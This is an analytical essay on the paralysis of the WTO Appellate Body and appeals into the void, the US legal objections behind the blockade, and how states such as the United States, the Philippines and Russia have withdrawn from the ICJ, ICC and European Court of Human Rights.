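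President Biden did not lift the block either. *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, from the Canadian research institute IISD, explains that his administration wanted members to reconsider appeals as part of broader talks on dispute settlement. The second Trump administration has kept up the objections. In *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting*, the US Trade Representative's office pointed out that the American concerns had persisted across administrations. The record supports this, so other members have little reason to expect a US election to solve the problem.

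The appointments proposal had 130 sponsors in February 2026, when Colombia presented it for the 95th time, and 132 by November. All seven seats were still empty in early December.

### Appeals into the void

Panels still hear cases, and a government that loses can still appeal, which only requires sending a notice. Because the Appellate Body has no judges, the appeal never ends, and Article 16.4 keeps the panel report from becoming binding. This is known as an appeal into the void. The losing government does not have to comply or file status reports, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

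The United States did this in February 2026 in the dispute over its clean-energy tax credits (DS623). China had complained in March 2024 about the Inflation Reduction Act, the Biden administration's main climate law. The act gave clean-energy projects a tax credit, and a bonus if all their steel and iron and a rising share of their other components came from the United States. Naidu (2026) explains in *Into the Void* that the American lawyers did not deny that the bonus broke WTO rules against favouring domestic goods. They relied entirely on an exception for measures that protect public morals, arguing that Americans had a moral objection to unfair competition.

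The panel examined how ministers and senators had promoted the law and found arguments about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing, but none about morals. It also observed that a project built with foreign steel lost only the bonus and kept the basic credit, which would be odd if the objection to foreign steel were moral. The panel ruled for China on 30 January 2026.

Without an appeal, the Dispute Settlement Body would have had to adopt the report by 31 March. The United States gave notice of its appeal on 23 February, and at the next day's meeting it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body again. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that China expressed disappointment, while the United States complained that the panel had missed a chance to address China's non-market policies. China is one of the few countries with a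 market large enough for its retaliation to hurt the United States. The appeal was therefore more useful to the United States than one against a small country, which might never have retaliated.

Naidu links the weak American defence to the empty Appellate Body, since a government that can prevent a ruling from taking effect has less need of good arguments. But Naidu also quotes a simpler explanation from Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank. The Trump administration could have defended the credits as a way to conserve natural resources or protect health, but that would have meant defending a Biden climate policy it wanted to destroy. Tucker's explanation would hold even if the Appellate Body were fully staffed.

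By early 2025 the WTO counted 32 panel rulings that governments had appealed to an Appellate Body that could not hear them. Eleven were in complaints against the United States, and two were in complaints it had brought. Those two concerned duties that China and Türkiye had imposed in response to American steel tariffs. The United States won both cases before panels but cannot enforce either ruling because China and Türkiye appealed.

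In July 2026 Naidu put the total at more than thirty appeals, over half of them by developing countries. Naidu lists ten such countries: China, the Dominican Republic, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Morocco, Pakistan, Panama, Thailand and Türkiye. It is arguable whether all ten count as developing, since two are among the world's largest exporters, but the practice has clearly spread far beyond the United States. The United States has also used it heavily. In January 2023 it appealed five panel reports, four on its steel and aluminium tariffs and one on its labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong.

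Even governments that want the Appellate Body back have blocked rulings by appealing to it while it cannot hear cases. In November 2025 the EU and Indonesia each appealed parts of a ruling on EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel. The EU said that it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to use the interim arbitration arrangement. This is a reasonable excuse, but the ruling still has no legal effect.

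The EU behaved differently in another dispute with Indonesia, over palm oil. It let members adopt the panel report in February 2025 and amended its rules in April 2026. Kanth (2026), in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, reports that Indonesia had already asked for permission to retaliate by then, and that the two sides later agreed on a procedure for the rest of the dispute. The later stages of a WTO dispute still work if neither party appeals.

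Some governments put off the choice. A panel issued its report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles on 28 July 2026, and in November the two countries asked for more time, until 17 December, before members considered it. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) describes a similar request by the parties to another dispute. Members would still adopt that report by reverse consensus if either party later asked them to, unless one appealed first. Such delays give the parties time to settle. But the losing government can still leave the talks and appeal, so the winner will probably have to accept less than the panel gave it.

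### What changed after 2019

Governments file far fewer WTO complaints than they used to. They filed 191 from 2010 to 2019, or about 19 a year. The WTO numbers complaints in the order they arrive, and the last one of 2019 was DS593. The EU's complaint about Chinese patent licensing, in January 2025, was DS632, which makes 39 in just over five years, or fewer than eight a year. The pace has hardly recovered since. Brazil's complaint about American duties, on which the two governments held consultations in September 2026, is DS646, only 14 later.

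The shutdown is probably not the only cause of the drop in complaints. The American steel tariffs of 2018 set off a burst of complaints that raised the earlier average, and the pandemic disrupted trade and diplomacy soon after the Appellate Body closed. Powerful governments can also get what they want by other means. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative's office told members that a bilateral trade agreement would deal with Indonesian import licensing, on which the United States had already won a WTO case. But the number of complaints has stayed low for almost seven years, long after the pandemic ended, so the loss of binding rulings is very likely part of the reason.

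The effect on trade policy is harder to establish. Some governments have kept measures that panels ruled against. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 so that companies would process it there. It lost a case to the EU in 2022, appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, and kept the ban. It might have kept the ban even if the ruling had become binding, since governments do not always comply with binding rulings. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) notes that the agenda for the Dispute Settlement Body's meeting of 27 October 2026 included eight that the losing governments had still not carried out. Governments can also reach a settlement after an appeal that cannot be heard. In December 2019, a week after the Appellate Body closed, the United States appealed a ruling on its duties on Indian steel. The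 two governments settled that case and five others in June 2023.

Comparing compliance with rulings before and after 2019 would not show whether governments now break the rules more often. A losing government can now keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, and governments presumably appeal the rulings they least want to obey. Compliance with the remaining rulings could therefore look better than before 2019 even if violations had increased. A useful study would have to follow every measure that a panel ruled against, including those in appealed cases, and check whether the government withdrew it.

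### The reform talks of 2026

At a ministerial conference in June 2022, WTO members set a 2024 deadline for repairing dispute settlement. Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) describes the talks that followed. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, led them from February 2023 until his government removed him a year later. Kanth repeats an allegation from unnamed sources that Washington had pressed for his removal. Usha Dwarka-Canabady of Mauritius took over, and members missed the deadline in December 2024.

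Those talks did produce draft text on narrowing appeals. One idea was to allow an appeal only if the disputed point materially changed what the loser had to do to comply. Another was to let the parties challenge a panel's mistakes more fully while its report was still a draft, so that they would have less to appeal. Both changes would reduce the judges' influence, which is what the United States says it wants, but it still did not allow appointments. Negotiators then made almost no progress in 2025 and none at a ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026.

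Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, a Brazilian diplomat who chairs the Dispute Settlement Body, restarted the talks on 23 June 2026, immediately after a meeting at which the United States blocked appointments for the 98th time. In September members agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history and what they had discussed since 2022, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). They are not yet negotiating a text. These talks are separate from the WTO's general reform talks, where one group is discussing the consensus rule that allows the blockade.

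The United States takes part in the reform talks but has doubts about the whole effort. In May it said that members should first consider whether a reformed dispute settlement system was viable. On 27 October it told the chair not to summarise members' views in future reports, because the sessions were informal and had no written record. Without summaries, the chair will find it harder to show where members agree. Some supporters of the Appellate Body are flexible about its future. The United Kingdom, for example, said in May that restoring a working system did not have to mean going back to the old one. Brazil proposed a smaller step in December 2025, a political commitment by members not to appeal into the void. This would require no new judges but would depend on governments keeping the promise even when they most wanted to avoid a ruling.

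The October session also covered a more radical option, making panel reports final. Without appeals, empty seats on the Appellate Body would not affect any dispute. A member could not easily stop panels by blocking appointments, because the Director-General can fill their seats. Under such a rule, the decision on American tax credits would have become binding by the end of March.

But if panel reports were final, members would lose a way to correct legal mistakes, and no one could settle the matter when two panels read the same rule differently. When governments could appeal, they usually did. The EU said in February that the tax credit ruling showed the need for appeals, although the panel had ruled against the United States. The 132 members that want judges appointed might also think that making panel reports final would make the American blockade permanent. Two governments can already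 agree between themselves not to appeal, but a general rule would require a treaty amendment. Amendments need consensus, so any government that wants to keep avoiding rulings by appealing to a body with no judges could block the change.

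## Why the United States turned against the Appellate Body

The United States says it keeps the Appellate Body's seats empty because the judges broke the rules that members had given them. The US Trade Representative's office makes this charge most fully in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), published two months after the body stopped hearing new appeals. The charge rests on Article 3.2 of the WTO's treaty on dispute settlement, under which rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the WTO agreements. But the same article lets the judges clarify those agreements, and the winning and losing governments can easily disagree about whether a ruling on a vague clause clarified an obligation or created one.

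### The charge of overreach

USTR's political argument is that Congress approved the WTO agreements, and if three judges in Geneva can extend them, Americans become subject to rules that nobody they elected has accepted. USTR repeated this in April 2026, telling WTO members that the limits on the judges were vital to American sovereignty.

The United States also says that it has suffered more than any other WTO member. By early 2020 other governments had filed 155 complaints against it, over a quarter of all WTO disputes, and no other member had faced a hundred. USTR adds that up to about 90 per cent of the disputes pursued against the United States ended in a finding that it had broken the rules, or between five and six such findings a year for 25 years. The yearly figure is correct only if nearly all 155 complaints led to a ruling, but many WTO complaints are settled or not pursued.

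A high loss rate is normal for defendants at the WTO, because governments mostly bring cases they expect to win. In 2018 President Trump's own Council of Economic Advisers put the United States' success rate as a complainant at about 86 per cent, slightly above the average for all members. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), a rebuttal on a trade-law blog, says the United States loses cases because it chronically breaks WTO rules.

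According to the WTO, the United States gave members its list of 56 examples of overreach in October 2026 and said in November that the breaches had become systemic. The United States had lost many of these disputes, so the number of examples is weak evidence that the judges were wrong. The rulings themselves are better evidence. The three groups of rulings that matter most to Washington all concern trade remedies, the extra duties a government may put on dumped, subsidised or surging imports.

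### Zeroing

A company dumps a product when it sells the product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually its price at home. If this injures an industry in the importing country, the government there may charge an anti-dumping duty no higher than the dumping margin, the gap between the two prices. To calculate the margin, officials combine many sales, some of which may be priced above the normal value. Zeroing means counting the margin on each of those sales as zero instead of as a negative number.

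Suppose a foreign company sells a pump at home for $100 and makes four sales to American customers.

| Sale | Export price | $100 minus export price | Same, with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $85 | $15 | $15 |
| Second | $95 | $5 | $5 |
| Third | $105 | −$5 | $0 |
| Fourth | $115 | −$15 | $0 |
| Total | $400 | $0 | $20 |
| Dumping margin | | 0 ÷ 400 = 0% | 20 ÷ 400 = 5% |

The company charges Americans $100 on average, the same as it charges at home. It therefore counts as dumping only if the calculation uses zeroing, which results in a duty of 5 per cent.

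USTR calls zeroing common sense because the two cheap sales did take place, and counting the two expensive ones would artificially reduce the margin. It also points out that the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not forbid the practice. Goldstein and Sykes (2025), in *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, side with the United States on the law, although they note that critics have long called zeroing a trick for inflating duties. They write that American negotiators deliberately kept any mention of it out of the agreement. The negotiators also won Article 17.6(ii), which requires judges to accept an anti-dumping measure that rests on any permissible reading of the text, even if they prefer another.

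The Appellate Body reasoned that a company dumps a product as a whole, so officials cannot leave out sales at prices too high to count as dumping. One provision of the agreement requires a "fair comparison" of prices, and another refers to "all comparable export transactions". The judges first ruled against zeroing in 2001, in a case that India had brought against the EU. They later applied the ban to the United States and extended it from new investigations to periodic reviews of existing duties. The extension is harder to defend, because the phrase "all comparable export transactions" appears in a sentence about the investigation phase.

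The judges also made little use of the clause on permissible readings. Robert Howse, a law professor at New York University, writes for IISD that they ignored it because they could not reconcile it with the general rules for interpreting treaties. Arbitrators in a later dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries did apply it, and Howse thinks they arguably did better. The United States therefore has a good case that the judges neglected a clause it had bargained for. But a more deferential court could still have decided that no permissible reading lets officials find dumping when a company charges the same average price in both countries.

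### Chinese state firms as "public bodies"

Governments may also charge duties to offset foreign subsidies. Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, a subsidy has to come from "a government or any public body", or from a private body acting on a government's instructions. Suppose a Chinese state-owned steel company sells cheap steel to a private firm that makes pipes and exports them to the United States. If the steel company is a public body, the cheap steel can count as a subsidy and the United States can tax the pipes. Otherwise, American officials have to prove that the government told the company to sell cheaply.

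The United States treated any company that a government controls as a public body. China challenged this, and in a ruling that took effect in March 2011 the Appellate Body held that the company must also possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. USTR objects that this test leaves almost no difference between a public body and a government, so the agreement would hardly need both terms. It also quotes a dissenting judge in a later case, who thought it was enough that a government could use its control of a company to convey financial value. Goldstein and Sykes find no basis in the text for the 2011 ruling and say that it badly damaged one of the few tools the United States had against Chinese industrial policy.

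The agreement uses "government" to cover both governments and public bodies, and deals with private bodies separately. This suggests that a public body should have something in common with a government beyond being owned by one. The clause on permissible readings does not help the United States here, because it covers only anti-dumping.

The ruling also restricted the United States less than its critics suggest. Goldstein and Sykes's example of the subsidies at stake is a cheap loan from a state-owned bank, but in the 2011 case the Appellate Body upheld the American finding that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies, because investigators had evidence that the banks carried out government functions. The United States lost on the steel and other suppliers, where it had relied mainly on ownership. So American officials can meet the test, but they need evidence about how each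 firm works, and the Chinese government has little reason to supply it.

### Safeguards

A safeguard is a temporary tariff or quota against a surge of imports that seriously injures a domestic industry, even if the imports are not dumped or subsidised. It lets a government legally protect an industry for a few years when the political pressure to do so becomes too strong to resist.

The original GATT of 1947 allowed safeguards against import surges that result from "unforeseen developments". The WTO's newer Safeguards Agreement leaves out this phrase. In a case about Argentine tariffs on shoes, and in later cases, the Appellate Body ruled that both texts apply, so before imposing a safeguard, a government must show that the developments were unforeseen. USTR says that neither text contains such a requirement, which goes too far because WTO members kept the old GATT article, including the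 phrase, in the new treaty. Goldstein and Sykes make the better objection that governments had for years treated the phrase as having no force and had dropped it from their own laws, so the ruling immediately made their safeguards illegal.

The judges also strictly enforced the Safeguards Agreement's rule that a government may not blame imports for injury that came from something else. In 2001, on complaints by Australia and New Zealand, the Appellate Body faulted the United States for not separating the harm that lamb imports did to its farmers from the harm done by a cut in their subsidies. Goldstein and Sykes doubt that anyone could separate the two. The cut raised farmers' costs and therefore their prices, which led some buyers to switch to imported lamb, so part of the harm from imports was also harm from the cut.

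The Appellate Body ruled against all six ordinary safeguards it reviewed between 1999 and 2003, four of them American. Its textual arguments were respectable, but its rulings left members hardly able to impose safeguards, a right they had reserved. This is probably the strongest American complaint about the substance of the rulings.

### Precedent and missed deadlines

Under the WTO agreement, only the members, acting together, can adopt interpretations of the treaties. In December 2007 a panel hearing a Mexican complaint about duties on stainless steel declined to follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings on zeroing. The Appellate Body reversed the panel in 2008 and said that panels should follow its interpretations unless they have "cogent reasons" not to. USTR notes that this phrase does not appear in any WTO agreement. It argues that a government can now lose a case because of a ruling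 in an earlier dispute in which it had no chance to argue.

Consistent rulings also help governments, which can plan better if a clause means the same thing from one case to the next. The treaty lists security and predictability among its aims. Howse found that panels mostly kept following the Appellate Body's case law after it shut down, when nobody could reverse them any longer. They seem to have found the old rulings useful. Closing the Appellate Body therefore did not free the United States from interpretations it disliked.

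Precedent would matter less if members could easily correct a bad ruling. They can formally adopt a new interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but in practice they decide by consensus, so a single government that likes a ruling can block any correction. The consensus rule kept the United States from overturning the decisions on zeroing, and it also lets the United States keep the Appellate Body's seats empty.

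The complaint about deadlines is simpler. The treaty's 90-day limit on appeals has no exceptions. The judges generally kept to it until 2011, then routinely missed it without consulting the parties, and some appeals took more than a year. Delay hurts the government that wins, because the WTO provides no compensation for past losses. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Appellate Body's defenders cite its lack of resources and the vagueness of the treaty texts. But the deadline is clear, and a lack of resources does not explain why the judges stopped asking the parties for more time. From 2017, the American blockade made the delays worse by leaving fewer judges to share the work.

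USTR also objects to an Appellate Body rule that let departing judges finish appeals they had begun. Some judges continued for more than a year after their terms ended, and they were paid only while an appeal remained open, which gave them a reason to work slowly. But the rule dated from 1996, and the United States did not make an issue of it until 2017. USTR's other procedural complaints are that the judges reviewed facts, including the meaning of national laws, and gave opinions on questions they did not need to decide.

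### The Walker principles

The draft decision from David Walker's talks in November 2019, known as the Walker principles, would have met most of the procedural complaints. Judges would have had to decide appeals within 90 days unless the parties agreed to more time. A judge whose term was ending could take no new appeals in the last 60 days, and could finish an old one only if the hearing had already taken place. The meaning of a country's own law would count as a fact, which the judges could not review. They could rule only on points that a party had raised, and only as far as the dispute required. Rulings would not create precedent, although panels should take earlier reports into account where relevant. The judges would even have had to apply the clause on permissible readings in anti-dumping cases.

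The United States refused the draft. Three months later USTR dismissed other members' proposals as "Band-aid solutions". It argued that the judges had ignored clear rules before, so new rules would be futile until members understood why. The argument has some merit, because the draft set no penalty for judges who broke its rules. But the United States would have risked little by accepting the draft and letting members fill the seats, because it could have gone back to blocking appointments if the new judges misbehaved.

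The United States more likely refused because the draft left the rulings on zeroing, public bodies and safeguards in place, and new judges would probably have followed many of them. USTR offered no terms of its own, and wrote that the purpose of its report was to explain the problem, "not dictate solutions". In April 2026 the office said only that filling the seats would restore the conditions that had caused the trouble. A government that mainly wanted quicker appeals and narrower rulings would probably have stated its terms by now.

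### Three explanations

Goldstein and Sykes, a political scientist and a law professor at Stanford, blame the US turn against the Appellate Body on rules that were too rigid to adjust to political shocks. Under GATT, they argue, a government in serious trouble at home could bend a rule without leaving the system. It could block a case, or agree with an exporting country to limit a surge of imports, even where this broke the letter of the agreement. Members still accepted about three-quarters of panel reports, and they authorised retaliation only once in almost half a century. The WTO replaced this system with a treaty about seven times as long and rulings that the losing government could not block.

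China joined the WTO in 2001, and the surge in its exports eliminated many jobs in American manufacturing regions, some of them in states that decide presidential elections. New rules on state-led economies required consensus, so China could block them. Existing safeguards were a poor fit because they are temporary and usually have to apply to every country, while China's industrial policies are long-term. Sykes repeated the case for flexibility in August 2026 in the Hoover Institution's *Lessons for Designing a Better Trading System*, noting that GATT members held eight rounds of negotiations between 1947 and 1994.

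Some who valued the Appellate Body accept part of this criticism. Jennifer Hillman, a former Appellate Body judge whom the Obama administration declined to support for a second term, testified to the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the strength of dispute settlement had contributed to a lack of balance in the WTO. Members could use litigation to get concessions they had failed to get through negotiation.

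Realists, who explain what states do mainly by their relative power, attribute the turn above all to China's rise. They argue that a court that limits all its members equally suits the strongest one while it is far ahead, but that those limits become dangerous to it once a rival is catching up, partly through subsidies that the rules barely cover. On this view, Washington would have turned against the Appellate Body even if the judges had been quick and careful.

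Pahis (2025), in *An Autopsy of the Appellate Body*, finds that no single theory explains why the United States turned against the body. Political and geopolitical changes made it too hard for the United States to comply with the rulings, but it could have disobeyed them openly and left the judges in place. Pahis argues that it destroyed the body instead because it expected this to damage its reputation less than open defiance would. WTO members had learned to value formal compliance more than the cooperation behind it, so a government that used its right to withhold consensus looked better than one that refused a ruling.

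### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Obama, 2009–2017 | Trump, 2017–2021 | Biden, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rules | Growing anger over trade remedy rulings, in both parties | A break, because the rules have not changed | No return while the rules stay the same |
| China's rise | Resistance mainly to rulings that help China | A break as the rivalry sharpens | No return while the rivalry lasts |
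| Defiance costs more than destruction | Outward compliance, with pressure through appointments | A blockade within the letter of the treaty | Appeals to the empty body, and little open refusal |

The Obama years fit the first explanation fairly well. Obama's administration gave up most zeroing in 2012, as the rulings required, and it used appointments to show its displeasure. The China explanation fits less well. The European Union, Japan and Mexico all won cases against American zeroing, and one of the rulings that the administration held against the South Korean judge Seung Wha Chang came from a dispute between Panama and Argentina. The American list of 56 examples starts in 2000, before China joined. Obama's trade officials also brought 16 complaints against China, which suggests they still saw the court as useful against it.

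The first Trump administration went from opposing particular judges to opposing all of them. Both the rigid-rules and China explanations predict a break, but neither explains why it came in 2017. The WTO's rules and China's strength had changed little since the year before, but the United States had a new president. Goldstein and Sykes could plausibly answer that anger over Chinese imports had helped to elect him, but the timing still depended a good deal on who won a close election.

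Biden's record is the best evidence against blaming Trump alone. He kept up the blockade and many of the tariffs, put duties of 100 per cent on Chinese electric cars, and introduced subsidies that broke WTO rules. Goldstein and Sykes read this as proof of bipartisan frustration, but it fits the China explanation equally well. Biden also had a more immediate motive, since a working Appellate Body would probably have ruled against his subsidies. The EU is a better test because it faced the same rigid rules and a similar surge of Chinese imports, yet wanted the Appellate Body restored. Rigidity therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The United States was also unusually confident that it could do better alone.

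Pahis's account of the method has mixed support. American officials are careful about formalities, and USTR still files regular status reports on old rulings that the United States has not fully carried out. But in 2022 the Biden administration openly rejected panel rulings on national security, including one against American steel and aluminium tariffs, and then appealed them to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

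Defying rulings had also carried fairly minor consequences. Howse recalls in the IISD article that the EU refused for years to comply with rulings on bananas and hormone-treated beef, and few people thought the system was collapsing. So it is less obvious that the United States had much reputation to save by destroying the Appellate Body instead. Destroying it also had a material advantage, because open defiance of a binding ruling can bring lawful retaliation. The United States avoided retaliation in the dispute over its clean-energy tax credits by appealing to the body when it had no members to hear the case.

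## Leaving a court's reach

The United States cannot empty the International Court of Justice (ICJ) of judges as it did the Appellate Body. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect the Court's 15 judges by majority vote, and no state has a veto. A great power that dislikes the Court's rulings can instead withdraw its consent to the Court's jurisdiction, as the United States has done four times since 1985.

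### How a state consents, and how it stops

Every UN member is a party to the World Court's statute, but this alone does not allow other states to sue it. A state can accept the Court's jurisdiction in general by filing a declaration under the optional clause, Article 36(2) of the statute. Any other state that has filed one may then sue it over questions of international law. The arrangement is reciprocal, so a state that excludes some kinds of dispute from its declaration cannot sue others over them.

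A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about a single treaty. According to *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019), treaty clauses play a greater role in the Court's work than declarations do. Some treaties put the clause in a separate optional protocol, so that a state can join the treaty without accepting the Court's jurisdiction. A state that joins the International Criminal Court (ICC) or the European Convention on Human Rights has no such choice, because membership includes accepting the relevant court's jurisdiction.

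| Form of consent | How a state withdraws it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration under the optional clause | It writes to the UN Secretary-General | Whatever the declaration promises: six months in the American one of 1946, none in the current British one |
| Clause in a treaty | It leaves the treaty | Set by the treaty: one year for the 1955 treaty between the United States and Iran |
| Optional protocol to a treaty | It leaves the protocol and can stay in the treaty | Sometimes unstated, as in the protocol on consular relations |
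| Membership of the ICC | It notifies the UN Secretary-General | One year |
| Membership of the European Convention | It notifies the Council of Europe | Six months |

Other states can still sue a departing state during its notice period. In November 2012 the World Court gave Nicaragua a large area of sea that Colombia claimed. Eight days later Colombia gave a year's notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, the Latin American treaty under which Nicaragua had sued. Nicaragua filed two more cases against Colombia within that year, the second a day before it ended, and the Court agreed to hear both.

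### The great powers and the World Court

In January 1974 France withdrew its declaration accepting the optional clause while a case against it was pending. Australia and New Zealand had sued it in May 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France replied that its declaration excluded national defence, and refused to appear. In June the judges ordered it not to let fallout reach the two countries while they considered the case, but France went on testing.

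This did not end the cases, because the Court normally keeps jurisdiction it had when a state sued. The judges closed them that December, after France had publicly promised to move its tests underground. Leaving did protect France in 1995, when it announced a new series of underground tests. New Zealand could not sue again under the optional clause and tried to reopen the old case. The Court refused because that case had concerned only atmospheric tests.

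The United States tried to leave more quickly. On 6 April 1984 it told the UN that its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction would immediately stop covering disputes with Central American states. Three days later Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. According to the ICJ (1984), Nicaragua relied on the declarations both countries had made under the optional clause. The American declaration promised six months' notice, but American lawyers argued that Nicaragua could have ended its own without any, and that reciprocity let the United States do the same. The judges answered that reciprocity applies to the commitments a state has accepted, not to how it may end them. In November 1984 they found by 15 votes to one that they could hear the case, partly on the basis of a separate trade treaty.

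The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985, and in October it gave the full six months' notice to end its acceptance of the clause. That acceptance ended in April 1986, less than three months before the Court ruled against it. The lawsuit is a better explanation for the withdrawal than the one American officials gave, which was that few countries accepted the clause. Fewer than a third of UN members did, and Britain was the only other permanent member of the Security Council among them, but this had been true for years without the United States leaving. Leaving could not stop the judgment, which the United States defied separately by ignoring it and vetoing a Security Council call to comply.

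The next American exit followed a case about Mexicans on death row. In *Avena* (2004) the World Court ruled that the United States had violated the consular rights of 51 of them, mostly by failing to tell them promptly that they could contact their consulate. A year later the United States left the protocol that had let Mexico sue. It had used the same protocol to sue Iran in 1979, after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. It stayed in the underlying treaty, so Americans arrested abroad still have the right to contact a consulate, but the United States can no longer use the protocol to sue a government that denies them that right.

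The United States announced two more exits on 3 October 2018. That day the Court ordered it to ensure that its renewed sanctions did not stop Iran from buying medicine, food and parts for civilian aircraft. Iran had sued under the Treaty of Amity, which the two countries signed in 1955, when the shah ruled Iran. Within hours the United States said it was ending the treaty. It also left a protocol on diplomatic relations that the Palestinians had just used to challenge the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem. The Iranian case went ahead anyway, and in February 2021 the judges confirmed that they could hear it.

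Of the Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction today. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the British declaration. It excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, and disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members have agreed to take part in the case. France and the United States have not returned to the clause. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever accepted it, and in 1972 the People's Republic of China disowned a declaration by the previous Chinese government. Smaller countries have left too. The UN Treaty Collection lists Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador among the states whose declarations have ended or expired.

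### Who has left the International Criminal Court

The ICC tries individuals, not states, for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. China, Russia and the United States never joined, but their citizens can face charges for crimes on a member's territory. In July 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign against the court that includes trying to persuade its members to leave.

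| State | Formal notice | Exit takes effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | October 2017 | Has left |
| Philippines | March 2018 | March 2019 | Has left |
| Hungary | June 2025 | Would have been 2 June 2026 | Still a member, after cancelling its notice |
| Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali | June 2026 | June 2027 | Members until then |
| Chad, Venezuela, Nauru, Tajikistan | Later in 2026 | Later in 2027 | Members until then |

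Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) counts 125 members, including seven that have given notice but not yet left. Chad cited the US campaign as a reason for leaving. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that a US official asked Chad on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and that Chad announced its withdrawal four days later. Tajikistan also had its own dispute with the court, which had criticised it in March for not arresting Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2025.

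In September 2025, before the American campaign began, the three military governments of the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, declared that they were leaving the court immediately. The treaty requires written notice followed by a year's wait, and they sent the notices nine months after the declaration, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026). They accused the court of being selective and political. Human Rights Watch notes that they did not mention the growing condemnation of atrocities by their own forces. Many of the court's early investigations did concern Africa, but African governments had asked for most of them.

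A notice period also gives a state time to reverse its decision to leave, as Hungary did. Viktor Orbán's government announced its withdrawal in April 2025, while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was visiting Budapest despite an ICC warrant for his arrest. Orbán lost power before the one-year notice period ended. The new parliament voted to stay by 133 to 37, with five abstentions, Newsday reported. Hungary cancelled its notice on 29 May 2026 (United Nations, *Hungary*, 2026), four days before the withdrawal would have taken effect. If the treaty had let Hungary leave at once, the new government would have had to rejoin.

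### The Duterte case

After a government leaves a court, the court may keep power over the government's earlier acts, which lawyers call continuing jurisdiction. Under Article 127(2) of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, withdrawal does not affect any matter "already under consideration by the Court" before it took effect. Whether the ICC could try Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, depended on what counts as under consideration.

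On 8 February 2018, the ICC's prosecutor announced a preliminary examination, an early review to decide whether to ask judges for permission to investigate killings in Duterte's "war on drugs". Five weeks later the Philippines gave notice that it would leave the court, and it left on 17 March 2019. The prosecutor did not ask for permission until May 2021, and the judges gave it that September. Duterte's lawyers argued that by then it was too late for the court to act.

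In the ICC Appeals Chamber's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), a majority held that the court could still try crimes committed while the Philippines was a member, because a preliminary examination had begun before the country left. The *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze* (2026) argues that the case should have been stopped, because an informal review by the prosecutor is too slight to count and the judges must authorise an investigation before a withdrawal takes effect. Lordkipanidze argued that a year gives the prosecutor enough time, and that the majority's reading lets the court act indefinitely and makes the right to leave meaningless.

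Burundi is Lordkipanidze's best example. The judges authorised an investigation there in October 2017, two days before its withdrawal took effect. But the case shows how little time a year's notice can leave, since the prosecutor had already been examining Burundi for six months when it gave notice. A government that wants to shield its officials can also refuse investigators entry until its withdrawal takes effect. Under the majority's reading, states also keep more of the right to withdraw than Lordkipanidze acknowledges, because the court gains no power over crimes committed after they leave. The charges against Duterte, for example, cover nothing after 16 March 2019, although he remained president until 2022.

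The open-ended timing is harder to defend. Duterte's lawyer, Nicholas Kaufman, told GMA Network that the court could now open an investigation "even twenty years down the line". The judgment gives the prosecutor a strong incentive to announce an examination whenever a member with a bad record gives notice of withdrawal, because an announcement takes far less work than a request to investigate. A deadline for turning an examination into an investigation would have protected both the court and the departing state.

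Duterte pleaded not guilty when his trial opened on 30 November 2026, as AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026) reports. The next day his lawyer asked the judges to throw out the case, saying the ICC had "supplanted" the Philippine courts, according to CNA's *Duterte's lawyer tells ICC his case should be tossed out* (2026).

Continuing jurisdiction made Duterte's trial lawful, but getting him to The Hague took an arrest. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025, after his family had fallen out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Burundi has had no such political break. In the nine years since Burundi left the ICC, the court has had legal power over crimes there but has put no one on trial for them. The rule preserves a case until somebody is willing to make an arrest, which may never happen.

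### Russia and the European Court

Russia was subject to the European Court of Human Rights as a member of the Council of Europe. On 15 March 2022, three weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia gave notice that it was leaving the Council. The other members expelled it the next day. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that leaves remains responsible for its actions for another six months, and the court applied this rule to Russia's expulsion. Russia therefore remained answerable for anything it did up to 16 September 2022.

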